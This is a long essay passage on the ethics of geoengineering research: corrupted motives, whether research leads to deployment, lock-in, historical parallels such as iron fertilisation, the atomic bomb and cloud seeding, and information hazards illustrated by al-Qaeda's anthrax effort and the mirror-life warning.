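The Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton connects the charge of corruption to particular speakers. In *Ethical Anxieties About Geoengineering* (2011), he argues that the ethics of geoengineering has to start from the world's failure to cut emissions, and he asks how each common reason for research relates to that failure. Some advocates want to buy time while engineers make clean energy cheaper. Others want geoengineering available for a climate emergency. Both groups treat it as a necessary evil, needed because people have not cut emissions soon enough, or may not. A third group sees no failure to excuse and says we should simply choose geoengineering if it turns out cheaper than cutting emissions.

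A scientist who has spent years pressing for emissions cuts can honestly give either of the first two reasons. Hamilton argues that a government or oil company that has blocked those cuts can't, because it has the power to cut emissions and its own reluctance is why anyone is considering geoengineering, the worse option. It would have to convince people that it couldn't cut emissions. He therefore expects such actors to prefer the economic reason, and he quotes the American politician Newt Gingrich, who said that geoengineering could address global warming for a few billion dollars a year instead of "penalising ordinary Americans". Hamilton also names two think tanks, the Heartland Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, that in his account denied human-caused warming but supported geoengineering. People who believe there is no problem don't need a remedy, so this support is hard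 to explain except as a way of resisting emissions cuts. But it may be deliberate strategy rather than self-deception.

Hamilton thinks geoengineering can provide "a kind of absolution" for those who do feel guilty. Most researchers see the failure to cut emissions as somebody else's, often with good reason, but he thinks they keep their integrity only if they go on working for cuts. If they don't, repeating that cuts come first can become a way of deflecting criticism. Taking money from a fossil-fuel company that wants to avoid its obligations would put them in moral danger.

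Hamilton's main evidence is the history of carbon capture and storage, which takes carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust and buries it. Soon after the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement, the United States and Australia, which were refusing to ratify it, began promoting the technology. Governments and coal companies then used its promise to justify building new coal plants. In 2009 the American stimulus bill set aside $3.4 billion for it, and Australia announced A$2.4 billion for a demonstration project. By the end of 2011, large projects in Scotland, the Netherlands and Australia had all been cancelled or shelved. Hamilton concludes that geoengineering research is "virtually certain" to weaken the incentive to cut emissions. The history shows that politicians used an unproven technology to defend what they wanted to do. It is weaker evidence that the technology changed their decisions, since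 governments already resisting Kyoto might well have found another excuse.

### What a suspect motive proves

Anyone can check whether the conclusion of the Arm the Future argument for geoengineering research follows from its premises, whatever the motives of the people making it. But the premises include estimates, for instance that emissions won't fall soon and that spraying would do less harm than the catastrophe. Motives affect how far we should trust these estimates, because we are relying on the judgement of whoever made them. A bribed surveyor's opinion that a house is sound is worth very little for the same reason.

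Even then, a suspect motive is only a reason to check an argument, and does not show that its conclusion is false. Most of what Gardiner says requires no more than such a check. He asks for special scrutiny of convenient arguments, particularly arguments from emergency.

Gardiner makes a stronger charge, which he calls creative myopia. An agent shows it by giving strong moral reasons for one course of action when the same reasons support other courses more strongly, and the agent has ruled those out from lesser motives that the reasons themselves condemn. For example, a government might say that its duty to future people requires it to fund aerosol research. The same duty is a stronger reason to close coal plants, which the government won't consider because of the next election. Outsiders can often find good evidence of this faulty reasoning by comparing what the government says with its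 other policies. But the charge is against the government, and the research might still be worth doing.

Di Paola points out that if corruption works by shifting people's judgement, we can't expect their judgement to resist it. He concludes that people need different motives more than better arguments, and recommends firm personal resolutions to live differently, for example by growing food locally. Gardiner finds this too rigid, because people who keep a resolution whatever they learn may entrench a mistake. For research policy, Di Paola's point suggests that people who would gain from the research should not be the ones checking the case for it.

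### Whether opponents have motives too

Opponents of research are obvious candidates for that job, but they have interests of their own. A philosopher in a cool, rich city who argues against studying geoengineering avoids any part in the harm it might do, and she faces little danger from the heat that spraying might have reduced. Her country also gives up nothing by refusing the research. She may think a great deal about the drought spraying could cause in one region and hardly at all about the deaths it could prevent in another, which would be the selective attention Gardiner describes.

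The energy scientist Jane Long and the philosopher Dane Scott want geoengineering research to proceed under careful rules. In *Vested Interests and Geoengineering Research* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2013), they group the interests that distort judgement under fortune, fear, fame and fanaticism. A company with a contract to spray would want to continue, and a scientist may want recognition, but rigid attachment to an ideology can mislead people just as badly. They say it can attract people on the right to geoengineering as a way to avoid regulation, and lead groups on the left to oppose even discussing the subject.

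Gardiner concedes that refusing to engage with geoengineering does not protect against corruption, and that people could use a distorted version of his argument as a scapegoat. He adds that concern for today's poor can be "a tempting cover" for ignoring those who come later. Both sides can invoke the poor in bad faith, so the test for creative myopia applies to both. A government that cites the suffering of Bangladesh to justify aerosol research should also be paying for sea walls there. Someone who opposes the research for the sake of the same people should be demanding emissions cuts and aid that would cost her own country a good deal.

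A defender of the corruption argument can reply that the fossil-fuel industry faces the greater temptation, because it stands to lose far more from emissions cuts than an academic stands to lose by changing her mind about research. That is a good reason to watch the industry more closely, but it doesn't make the academic's estimate of the risks correct.

The accusation also depends on who wants the technology. Hamilton says that the ethical position would be reversed if a small, threatened country such as the Maldives decided to spray. Such a country has no power to stop the warming and could argue that the large emitters had left it no choice. If he is right, the country could hardly be faulted for wanting to know beforehand what spraying would do. At present, though, richer countries pay for nearly all the research, so Hamilton's suspicion applies to most of it.

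### Public research and conflicts of interest

Long and Scott would limit the influence of vested interests by changing how governments organise research. They want the research publicly funded, so that elected officials are accountable for it, and they want no patents on the results. They would give the work to institutions that also study emissions cuts and adaptation, because a body devoted only to geoengineering would have to argue for its own abolition if the idea proved bad. Scientists would get credit for showing that a method fails. One team would develop a proposal while another looked for flaws in it, a practice that nuclear weapons laboratories used when secrecy limited ordinary peer review.

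Long and Scott cite SPICE as an example of public discussion working. This British project planned in 2011 to spray a small amount of water from a tethered balloon. The discussion revealed that one investigator had intellectual property interests in the balloon technology, and people saw the experiment as a rush towards deployment. The investigators called it off. Long and Scott think the investigators' honesty earned them trust, but would have preferred an independent board to advise the government to stop the experiment.

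Measures like these are a good answer to the worry that we can't trust our own reasons for wanting research, because they show the estimates to people who gain nothing from a favourable result. Refusing public money could make that worry worse. Private investors hoping to make a profit already fund part of the work, and they would fund a larger share unless a ban covered them too.

The rules do much less to address the prediction that governments will use the research as an excuse. A minister can misuse an honest finding as easily as a biased one. According to Hamilton, impartial experts warned from the outset that the promise of carbon capture was exaggerated, but governments relied on it anyway. Enthusiasm faded only when the projects ran into technical and financial trouble. Public funding even gives the work to the governments whose reluctance to cut emissions caused the concern. They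 could reassure critics by closing coal plants before paying for any aerosol research, but if Gardiner's theory is right, few will do so voluntarily.

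## Whether researching a technology leads to its use

A government could also misuse geoengineering research by going on to spray when it shouldn't. Many opponents expect this because they think people find it hard to leave a technology unused once they have paid for it and learned to build it. They often call this a slippery slope. In this version of the predicted-misuse argument, the wrong response in the first premise is deployment itself. Since spraying might one day be the right decision, opponents would have to show that research makes deployment more likely even when there are good reasons against it.

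### Cicerone's plan and Gardiner's reply

Ralph Cicerone proposed allowing free research under a moratorium on testing and use, to keep research from turning into deployment. As Gardiner reports it, peer-reviewed publication would weed out bad proposals and encourage good ones, and scientists would agree on the moratorium among themselves. The public would join in once the research had produced some good concrete proposals.

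Gardiner doubts that work on geoengineering would stop at research. People like to justify money they have already spent, even though they can't get it back by spending more. A big project also usually creates institutions whose job is to promote it. The philosopher Don Maier suggested to him that these institutions would compete with others, so a geoengineering institute might discourage work on emissions cuts. Gardiner therefore thinks the best time to stop a project is sometimes before anyone has spent the money or founded the institute.

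Gardiner also worries about the moratorium itself. Anyone can read the journals, so a rogue scientist, engineer or government that never agreed to the moratorium could use the results. Published work on droplet size or release height would save such a user years of trial and error. Gardiner asks why the rest of humanity should leave a decision about the planet's future to a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists.

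Guarding against both misuse and exaggerated claims is hard. Secrecy might keep the results from a rogue government, but it would also stop outside critics from checking whether an institute had exaggerated its success.

The philosopher Dale Jamieson had raised similar concerns in 1996, ten years before Crutzen's essay. *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments* (Andow 2023) reproduces a summary of the main ones. Jamieson thought that our culture treats developing whatever we can as an imperative, and that scientists generally want their projects to continue. The legal scholar Albert Lin added that even very basic and safe research creates a group of scientists who will lobby for development and eventually deployment. According to Gardiner, Jamieson held that research could still be justified, but only if people also studied the ethics of geoengineering.

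Research might also make solar geoengineering seem normal. A contributor to Legal Planet's *Should there be a non use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2023) fears that this would help governments put off emissions cuts. But the contributor also thinks most people's first reaction is that the idea is stupid and possibly evil, and expects that view to spread if unregulated research continues. So far the idea has become more familiar without becoming widely accepted. Talati's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2025) describes how it moved within a few years from the margins of climate discussion to a more visible and more contested position. The bans in several American states came in the same years as most of the funding.

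### McKinnon on lock-in

In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon gives the most detailed account of how research could lead to deployment. Following Jamieson, she says that a society is locked in to a technology when it keeps it because giving it up would cost too much, rather than for its own advantages, as with the world's dependence on fossil fuels. She describes four self-reinforcing processes that could lock society in to geoengineering.

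One way research could lead to use is through economies of scale. A research programme is expensive to start, and once running it attracts further money that might have gone to a better alternative. Another is through learning, because the people running the programme keep improving their method, which weakens the case for trying a different one. Expectations adapt too. People tend to prefer whatever already exists, and children who grew up under a sky whitened by aerosols might not miss a blue one. Finally, each national programme gives other governments a reason to speed up their own, as happened in the nuclear arms race.

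Economies of scale and learning explain why one method of geoengineering might crowd out another, but they don't by themselves explain why anyone would deploy the method that prevails. McKinnon connects them to deployment by arguing that at some point the only way to test the technology in the field is to use it on the whole planet. She is right about the largest questions, since no small experiment could show how years of spraying would change the monsoon. But a government can stop short of a full test and accept that it doesn't know, as regulators do when they refuse a drug whose safety nobody has established. Her argument therefore depends on whether the people in charge would be willing to leave those questions unanswered.

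She thinks the early stages of this process matter most, because the first choices take up money, attention and political support that later alternatives would need. She is concerned about termination shock, which a war, sabotage or a natural disaster could cause by interrupting a long deployment.

McKinnon uses a test from the philosopher Henry Shue to decide whether this danger calls for precautions. Under this test, people should take precautions against a possible loss, even if they can't put a number on its probability, when the loss would be massive and its likelihood is significant because they understand well how it would come about and can see the conditions for it building up. Shue adds that the precautions must not cost too much, which McKinnon takes for granted here. A severe termination shock would clearly be a massive loss. Whether the conditions for lock-in are building up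 is, she says, "an entirely empirical question" and far from settled. She cites a review which found that assessments of geoengineering had framed the problem narrowly and so left out some of the alternatives, but this falls short of a commitment to spray.

She therefore doesn't call for a moratorium. She wants overseers who watch continuously for signs of lock-in and can quickly cut off funds, withdraw ethical approval or close a programme. She would apply this even to modelling and laboratory work, which most proposals leave to the scientists. In her view, research without such safeguards would wrong future people even if everything turned out well. She imagines a deployment that begins in 2060, allows time for emissions cuts, winds down gradually from 2160 and leaves a stable climate by 2300. The people of 2300 could still complain that we had risked their safety, just as a drunk driver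 who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong.

Comparing the research to drunk driving explains why a good outcome would not excuse recklessness, but it assumes that the research is reckless. People know roughly how dangerous drunk driving is because it has caused so many crashes, whereas there is no comparable record of lock-in from climate research. Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, thinks that research on aerosol injection could start a slippery slope to deployment but notes that few people have studied how.

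McKinnon's safeguards still make sense, because they do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. But lock-in, by her definition, makes stopping difficult. If overseers wait for clear signs of it, their government may no longer be willing to let them act.

### Callies and Andow on what the argument has to prove

In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Callies restates the opponents' case as an argument: if we research aerosol injection, it will lead to deployment; we have decisive moral reasons not to deploy it; so we ought not to research it. The reasons must be decisive because even serious reasons against deployment could be outweighed by reasons in favour.

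Callies accepts that there are decisive reasons not to deploy now, when scientists know so little about the effects, but he sees no way to show that there always will be. That depends on how bad climate change gets and on what spraying would do to rainfall, and more research may be the only way to find out. He also denies that research must lead to deployment. Only one pharmaceutical compound in nine gets from research to development, and South Africa built a nuclear bomb and then dismantled it.

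Andow replies that the opponents don't need to claim that deployment is inevitable. Jamieson did call it "inexorable", but Andow finds that hard to take literally. The more reasonable worry is that decision-makers will not be responsive enough to the moral reasons against deploying. For instance, researchers might discover that spraying would ruin harvests in one region, and the government might deploy the technology anyway because of the research programme's momentum.

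Andow turns this into a precautionary argument. He argues that if there is a credible threat that a serious, unregulated research programme would generate such momentum, with catastrophic results, the right response is to take precautions, so nobody should start such a programme unless effective regulation can control the momentum. He leaves open whether the threat is credible and says this depends a lot on the kind of research. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported "low agreement" about whether research would create a slippery slope or whether regulation could prevent harmful results. Andow objects that the panel answered the wrong question, since experts can disagree about whether something will happen and still regard it as a credible threat.

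His version is harder to refute than the one Callies attacks, but it also proves less. The predicted-misuse argument depends on others *probably* responding wrongly, while his requires only a credible threat, which may be quite improbable. He therefore has to rely on the principle of precaution, which applies to restricting research as well as to allowing it. There is also a credible threat that a government facing a climate disaster would spray in a panic without knowing what would happen. McKinnon answers that a well-tested method could be more dangerous than an untested one in the hands of a ruthless regime because it would be more likely to work. That is true of a regime that wants to harm others or protect its own advantages, but a frightened government that wants to help its people would do less damage with better information.

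Andow and Callies differ little in practice, since Andow would allow well-regulated research and Callies wants regulators who can stop it. If Andow is right to worry about momentum, the historical record should contain cases in which people continued with a technology after the evidence had turned against it or after their reason for wanting it had disappeared.

### Iron in the ocean

Research can turn people against a technology by finding defects or exposing exaggerated claims. *A modest defense of scientific research into geoengineering strategies* (Winsberg, 2020) argues that public research on aerosol injection would, on balance, reduce the risks of biased claims and unilateral use. Ocean iron fertilisation, another form of geoengineering, provides the best historical evidence for this hopeful view.

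Algae in parts of the open ocean grow slowly because the water contains too little iron. In 1988, the science writer John Gribbin and the oceanographer John Martin proposed adding iron. This should make the algae multiply and absorb carbon dioxide, and when they die, some of the carbon should sink to the depths and stay there for centuries. Critics warned that even safe field trials would lead gradually to large-scale use and would weaken the will to cut emissions.

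Scientists went on to carry out more than a dozen field experiments in which they added iron to patches of ocean and tracked the algae and the carbon. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky and the geoengineering policy specialist Andy Parker write in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, a 2021 article in Issues in Science and Technology, that the experiments cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised concerns about side effects. Major policy reports became less favourable, and funders moved on to more promising ways of removing carbon dioxide. In a later study of experts who favoured a mix of carbon removal methods, fewer than 10% wanted to include iron fertilisation. Bodansky and Parker add that if opponents had confined the research to laboratories, the early claims would have gone untested, and governments might have tried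 the method on a large scale in a crisis.

This is a clear case of people responding to bad news, so it counts against Andow's worry. The scientific doubts had persuaded governments and funders, but in 2012 a private company still put about 100 tonnes of an iron compound into the Pacific off western Canada, hoping to revive the salmon fishery and sell carbon credits.

Aerosol research may also not produce results as discouraging as those for iron fertilisation, which disappointed at its intended purpose. Aerosols would almost certainly cool the planet, as volcanoes have shown, and O'Loughlin and Visioni report broad agreement among scientists that injection is technically feasible. Research would therefore have to deter governments by revealing harmful side effects, but a government that badly wants the cooling can accept those, especially if they fall on other countries. Gardiner notes that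 some scientists support the research because they are confident it will show that there are no good proposals. He says they assume that more science will overcome political pressures that the existing science has not.

Bodansky and Parker accept that the research might make aerosol injection look safe or simply reveal more uncertainties. They think even a better sense of the uncertainties would help, because it would discourage leaders from believing in an easy fix.

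### Britain after 2009

Their other case is Britain in the 2010s. After the Royal Society's 2009 report recommended spending £100 million on geoengineering research, a parliamentary committee held an inquiry and the government funded three projects on solar geoengineering. Bodansky and Parker argue that if a slippery slope existed, a Conservative government that might have preferred engineering to regulation should have gone down it. But the projects ended in 2014 and nobody renewed them. By 2021 British carbon emissions had fallen by more than 30% since the report, and the country had legally committed to reaching net zero.

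Events since then have made this case less convincing. Britain is now the main government funder of future research, through ARIA, which is willing to pay for outdoor experiments. Britain has not decided to deploy anything, but the interest that seemed to have died out in 2014 has come back on a much larger scale. The earlier projects can't be blamed for this alone, because the world also got hotter and emissions kept rising.

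Bodansky and Parker acknowledge that nobody knows how far Britain would have cut its emissions if it had never heard of geoengineering. Experiments on individuals avoid that problem. A Yale team gave some British and American participants information about geoengineering and others information about regulating pollution, and those who read about geoengineering became slightly more concerned about climate change. Studies in Germany and Sweden have found similar reactions, but all these participants were ordinary people responding to a new idea, and ministers with budgets to balance may react differently.

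### Bombs and rainmaking

The atomic bomb is the best-known case supporting the view that researching a technology leads to its use. The United States began its bomb project largely because scientists and officials feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the Americans dropped two bombs on Japan that August. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the project in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up their attempt, but hardly any of his colleagues followed him. The work continued after the original reason for it had gone, as one would expect from Andow's account of momentum.

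The war with Japan partly explains this, since it gave the American government a new reason to want the bomb. More importantly, the project aimed to build a usable weapon from the beginning, so it is better evidence about programmes that set out to build something than about research in general. The arms race that followed fits McKinnon's point about countries reacting to one another. Even so, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several have built large numbers of them.

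Cloud seeding is a closer parallel, because it also involves spraying particles to change the weather. American scientists developed it in the 1940s, and many people hoped it would help farmers. During the Vietnam War the US military seeded clouds over enemy supply routes to lengthen the rainy season. It did so even though researchers were still arguing about how much rain seeding could produce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Can Solar Geoengineering Be Used as a Weapon* (2024) traces much of today's fear of weaponised geoengineering to this episode. The episode also led governments to agree to the convention against hostile environmental modification, so the rules came only after one of them had used the technology.

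South Africa's government, by contrast, decided around 1990 to dismantle the several nuclear bombs it had built. Callies takes this to show that a country can spend heavily on a technology, succeed in building it and still give it up. Brazil abandoned a secret military programme at about the same time, before it had produced a weapon.

These decisions show that governments can abandon a technology even after investing heavily in it. But South Africa's leaders said they gave up their bombs because the threats they had built them against had receded as the Cold War ended. Geoengineering research is a response to warming, which is still getting worse, so governments are unlikely to lose interest because the threat has receded. Giving up a weapon is also much easier than ending a deployment that is already masking a degree of warming. The South African case is therefore an encouraging sign that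 governments could give up geoengineering before deployment, but very little evidence of what would happen afterwards.

### How much the cases can prove

Both sides chose examples to fit their arguments. Technologies that people studied and then dropped are easy to forget, so the bomb comes to mind more readily than iron fertilisation, which probably makes research seem more likely to lead to use than it is. None of these writers offers a proper test, which would take every technology of a certain kind, including the forgotten ones, and count those that people went on to use against good advice.

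Callies's figure for drugs comes closest, but the drug industry is very different. A drug company examines many compounds to find one that works, so most fail even when the search succeeds. Aerosol injection has one leading candidate, sulfur dioxide, and a handful of alternatives. Government agencies can also refuse to approve drugs, whereas no body oversaw geoengineering research when Callies wrote in 2019. He thought that needed to change.

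Governments also often pay for research because they already want to use the result. The bomb project led to the bomb partly because its sponsors wanted one, so the bomb's use after the research does not show how much the research contributed to the decision to use it. Anyone judging a geoengineering programme should therefore ask what its sponsor plans to do with the results. A company that needs to sell cooling to repay its investors is more like the bomb's sponsors than a university group is when it studies whether cooling would change rainfall.

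The cases don't support a general prediction that research leads to wrongful use. The danger should still be taken seriously, because the bomb and cloud seeding both show that a determined government can go ahead despite doubts. The first premise is most believable for programmes whose sponsors already want to deploy the technology, and much less so for research meant to inform a decision.

### Modelling, field trials and engineering

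Whether research leads to use depends on the kind of research as well as its sponsor. A computer simulation of the monsoon is of very little help in building a spray nozzle, and it may reveal a reason not to spray. Modelling can still influence policy, for instance if every scenario that experts study assumes that somebody will deploy the technology. Engineering work brings deployment closer more directly, because it removes practical obstacles.

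O'Loughlin and Visioni use a similar distinction to defend small outdoor experiments. They associate the risk of lock-in with feasibility tests, which may give the impression that deployment is certain and only the method is undecided. They think experiments designed to correct climate models are different, though they acknowledge that some people worry about lock-in there too. They propose that such an experiment is worth doing if it is scientifically rigorous, environmentally safe, useful and transparent. Transparency includes telling the public the experiment's purpose and involving the communities concerned.

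To judge an experiment's usefulness, O'Loughlin and Visioni start from a chart that ranks each uncertainty by how likely scientists are to be wrong about it and how much it would matter if they were. They then apply this approach to three imagined experiments. One would release a tiny amount of a mineral such as calcium carbonate to see how it affects ozone. It ranks high on the chart because little is known about the effect and serious ozone loss would be very harmful, but the researchers would still have to explain why a laboratory experiment wouldn't be enough and whether modellers would use the result. Another would drop sulfate into clouds over the sea to imitate particles falling from the stratosphere. O'Loughlin and Visioni would reject this one based on the chart, since it would not change overall understanding much and small volcanic eruptions could provide similar observations.

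The remaining example is an experiment that would release 1,000 kg of sulfur dioxide in the polar stratosphere, using three different technical arrangements. They find it useful, supposing that earlier studies have shown the details of the release to be crucial. They also consider it safe, because an Icelandic eruption in 2014 released more than 100,000 kg of sulfate within a few hours. They expect some people to see the experiment as a step towards deployment.

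Those people would have a point, because the experiment would improve the models but also teach engineers how to release the gas from an aircraft so that it spreads properly, which a government planning to spray would need to know. O'Loughlin and Visioni admit that the boundary between experiments and feasibility tests is sometimes fuzzy, and here one flight would serve both purposes. None of their four criteria covers how much the result would help someone who wanted to deploy. A funder worried about misuse would have to assess that separately, and might approve the calcium carbonate experiment while refusing this one. O'Loughlin and Visioni also acknowledge that their criteria assume the wider research programme is worth pursuing.

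Callies suggests a way to act on such differences. The World Health Organization has recommended a system for testing genetically modified mosquitoes in which a project needs a regulator's approval before each new stage, such as moving from the laboratory to a field trial. For geoengineering, the regulator could require a simple majority of its panel for an early stage and unanimity for a small deployment. Callies would also give the public an official voice, because insiders may fail to stop research when they should.

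ARIA has adopted something similar for its own programme. It will consider funding an outdoor experiment only if the proposal meets conditions on scale and safety and there is no other way to get the information. But ARIA sponsors the programme, and Gardiner's point about institutions that promote their own projects is a good reason to let somebody else make the final decision on any large trial.

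## Publicity that draws attention to a danger

A paper can make misuse more likely even if it contains nothing an engineer could use. If it persuades readers that a technology is powerful, people who would misuse it may decide to look into it. A warning can do this as easily as an advertisement. The best-documented cases come from biology rather than climate science.

### Data, ideas and attention

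The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by what the information consists of. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ or the blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb. Data in this sense includes working instructions as well as new measurements. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. For example, a trained physicist who hears that splitting atoms could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and news that another country has built one shows that it can be done. An attention hazard arises when someone raises the risk by drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that was already public.

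Geoengineering research can pose data, idea and attention hazards. A table of the best droplet sizes and release heights would be a data hazard. The first suggestion that sulfur in the stratosphere could cool the planet was an idea hazard. Crutzen's 2006 essay mostly added attention, since scientists had been advising the American government on geoengineering for decades. Each hazard calls for a different precaution. A researcher can leave a table out of a paper, but nobody can take back an idea that is already in print. With an attention hazard, people can control only how much they emphasize the idea and to whom.

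Bostrom catalogued ways information can do harm, but he did not estimate how common or serious they are. The mere possibility of an attention hazard is therefore no evidence that a particular warning will create one.

### How emphasis helps an attacker

Emphasis matters because most ways of doing harm are impractical, and finding one that would work takes time and resources. Suppose a group can investigate only five of a hundred possible weapons, and only one of the hundred is within its abilities. If it chooses at random, it has a 5% chance of including that one. If experts then publish a list of the ten weapons they fear most, the workable one is among them, and the group picks its five from the list, the chance rises to 50%. The group could already have read about all ten in a library, but it would not have known which to investigate first.

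The example is invented, and it depends on the experts being right. If the workable weapon isn't on their list, the group will waste its effort. Accurate warnings are therefore the most dangerous. Bostrom notes that the better defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

Trying to hide an idea is also risky, because an enemy who notices may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example of a ban that backfired is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to suppress it.

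### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

The standard evidence for attention hazards is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaeda's military chief in April 1999. He had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". His enemies had kept saying how much it worried them that such weapons were easy to make. The two men started a small weapons programme the following month.

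In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest that he may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then US defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. American forces in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of this scene.

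The message is good evidence in some respects. Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no obvious reason to flatter or mislead the enemy, and he wrote just as the programme was starting. A reporter found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul. The seller claimed the computer had been stolen from the military chief's office.

The link to Cohen is much weaker, since the part of the message that Pita and Gunaratna quote doesn't name him. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, instead thought al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Newspapers around the world covered that attack, and no official could have kept it quiet.

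Al-Qaeda's general ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction is also older than Cohen's broadcast. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. Pita and Gunaratna report that the structure it adopted early in that decade included a committee on such weapons. Zawahiri most plausibly meant that the American warnings helped turn this existing ambition towards biology, perhaps sooner than would otherwise have happened.

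The programme achieved little. It began with $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, so Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The American invasion ended his successor's work in 2001. Harmouch thinks the effort was more advanced than people remember and that only the invasion stopped it. Pita and Gunaratna put more weight on the group's failure to recruit qualified scientists. On either account, drawing al-Qaeda's attention did not remove the practical obstacles. Cohen's claim was also greatly exaggerated, so he may have encouraged the group to spend time on something it could not do.

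The FBI concluded that a biological weapons researcher employed by the US government sent the fatal anthrax letters of 2001. He would have known about anthrax without politicians' warnings. But the letters helped convince President Bush's officials that terrorists were about to use weapons of mass destruction. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2026, traces the invasion of Iraq partly to this fear. Some 200,000 Iraqi civilians died in the invasion and the civil war that followed. In the same period, the few weapons of this kind that terrorists managed to make were crude and killed few people. Publicity about a danger can therefore do harm by frightening people, as well as by tempting some to exploit it.

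Bergen does not expect the terrorists' poor record to last, because artificial intelligence and synthetic biology are making the necessary skills easier to acquire. If he is right, attention hazards will become more serious, because drawing a group's attention to a weapon it can't make does little damage until the group can get help making it.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists had to decide whether to publicise the danger of mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, but scientists might one day build one in a laboratory, and some had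 begun early work towards it.

Immune systems largely work by molecules fitting together, and mirror-image molecules may not fit. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to her left glove not fitting her right hand. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, concluded that mirror bacteria could probably evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants, as well as most of the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species. Most of the 38 authors began as sceptics, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

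They weighed this against rather small benefits. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The authors therefore recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making certain components, such as a complete mirror genome. They proposed no new restrictions on other work with mirror molecules.

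Predicted misuse is only part of the authors' case, since a mirror bacterium could also escape by accident. Misuse becomes important when someone proposes a safeguard, such as engineering a bacterium that can survive only in the laboratory. They reply that other people could remove the safeguard fairly easily once the organism existed, or copy the method and leave the safeguard out.

*Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, the detailed study published with the article, concedes that its release would inevitably draw attention to a destructive possibility, but gives two reasons for releasing it anyway. The first is that well-meaning scientists were the people most likely to create mirror bacteria, and they would carry on unless told about the risk. Some of the most dangerous modifications would have seemed like ordinary laboratory conveniences. The second is that the technical barriers were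 still high. Making a mirror bacterium within ten years would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, so a malicious group could do little with the warning in the near term, and governments and scientists had time to put controls in place.

This reasoning is persuasive for mirror life because the people who most needed the warning were willing to act on it, whereas Cohen's audience included enemies who wanted such a weapon. The idea of mirror life was also not secret. According to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades, though nobody had assessed them thoroughly. The publication was therefore mainly an attention hazard, though it also added some detail.

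Few scientists have defended building mirror organisms. John Glass, one of the authors, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists disagree about how much related research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image proteins, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are still a long way off and that fear of them should not hold back the study of mirror molecules. A conference in the United States that year brought together more than 125 people to discuss how to govern the science as it developed, rather than whether to do it at all (*A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life*, 2025).

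*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026. Ireland wrote a month later that prevention was proving harder than one might expect. Nobody has yet made a mirror organism, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that one is likely ten to thirty years away. The warning has clearly reached researchers, funders and the WHO. It is much harder to know whether it has also interested anyone malicious. Two years without any sign of misuse prove little, because nobody could have built the organism in that time.

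### Crutzen's essay and hostile geoengineering

Crutzen also drew wide attention to a little-discussed possibility, but he wanted scientists to study it, whereas the mirror life paper called for them to stop. Aerosol injection is also technically easier, so a large country could develop it much sooner than anyone could build a mirror bacterium.

How hard attackers would have to search matters less in this case, because aerosol injection is the best-known method of cooling the planet and a government looking for one would quickly find it. Attention to it could still do harm by encouraging politicians to relax their emissions cuts, and withholding engineering details would not prevent that.

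Some geoengineering research does raise the older worry that enemies will misuse the findings. Most climate models assume that one well-meaning planner controls the spraying and wants only to limit warming. A few scholars want to study more hostile or self-interested uses, such as an oil exporter that sprays to keep selling oil, rival countries that try to cancel out each other's spraying, or a government that deliberately disrupts another country's monsoon. They argue that policymakers will be too optimistic if they see only the ideal case. They also admit that a hostile government could learn from their results how to threaten civilians, and that armed forces would want to keep such results to themselves. Even so, they conclude that the research should go ahead, with early ethical review and rules requiring openness.

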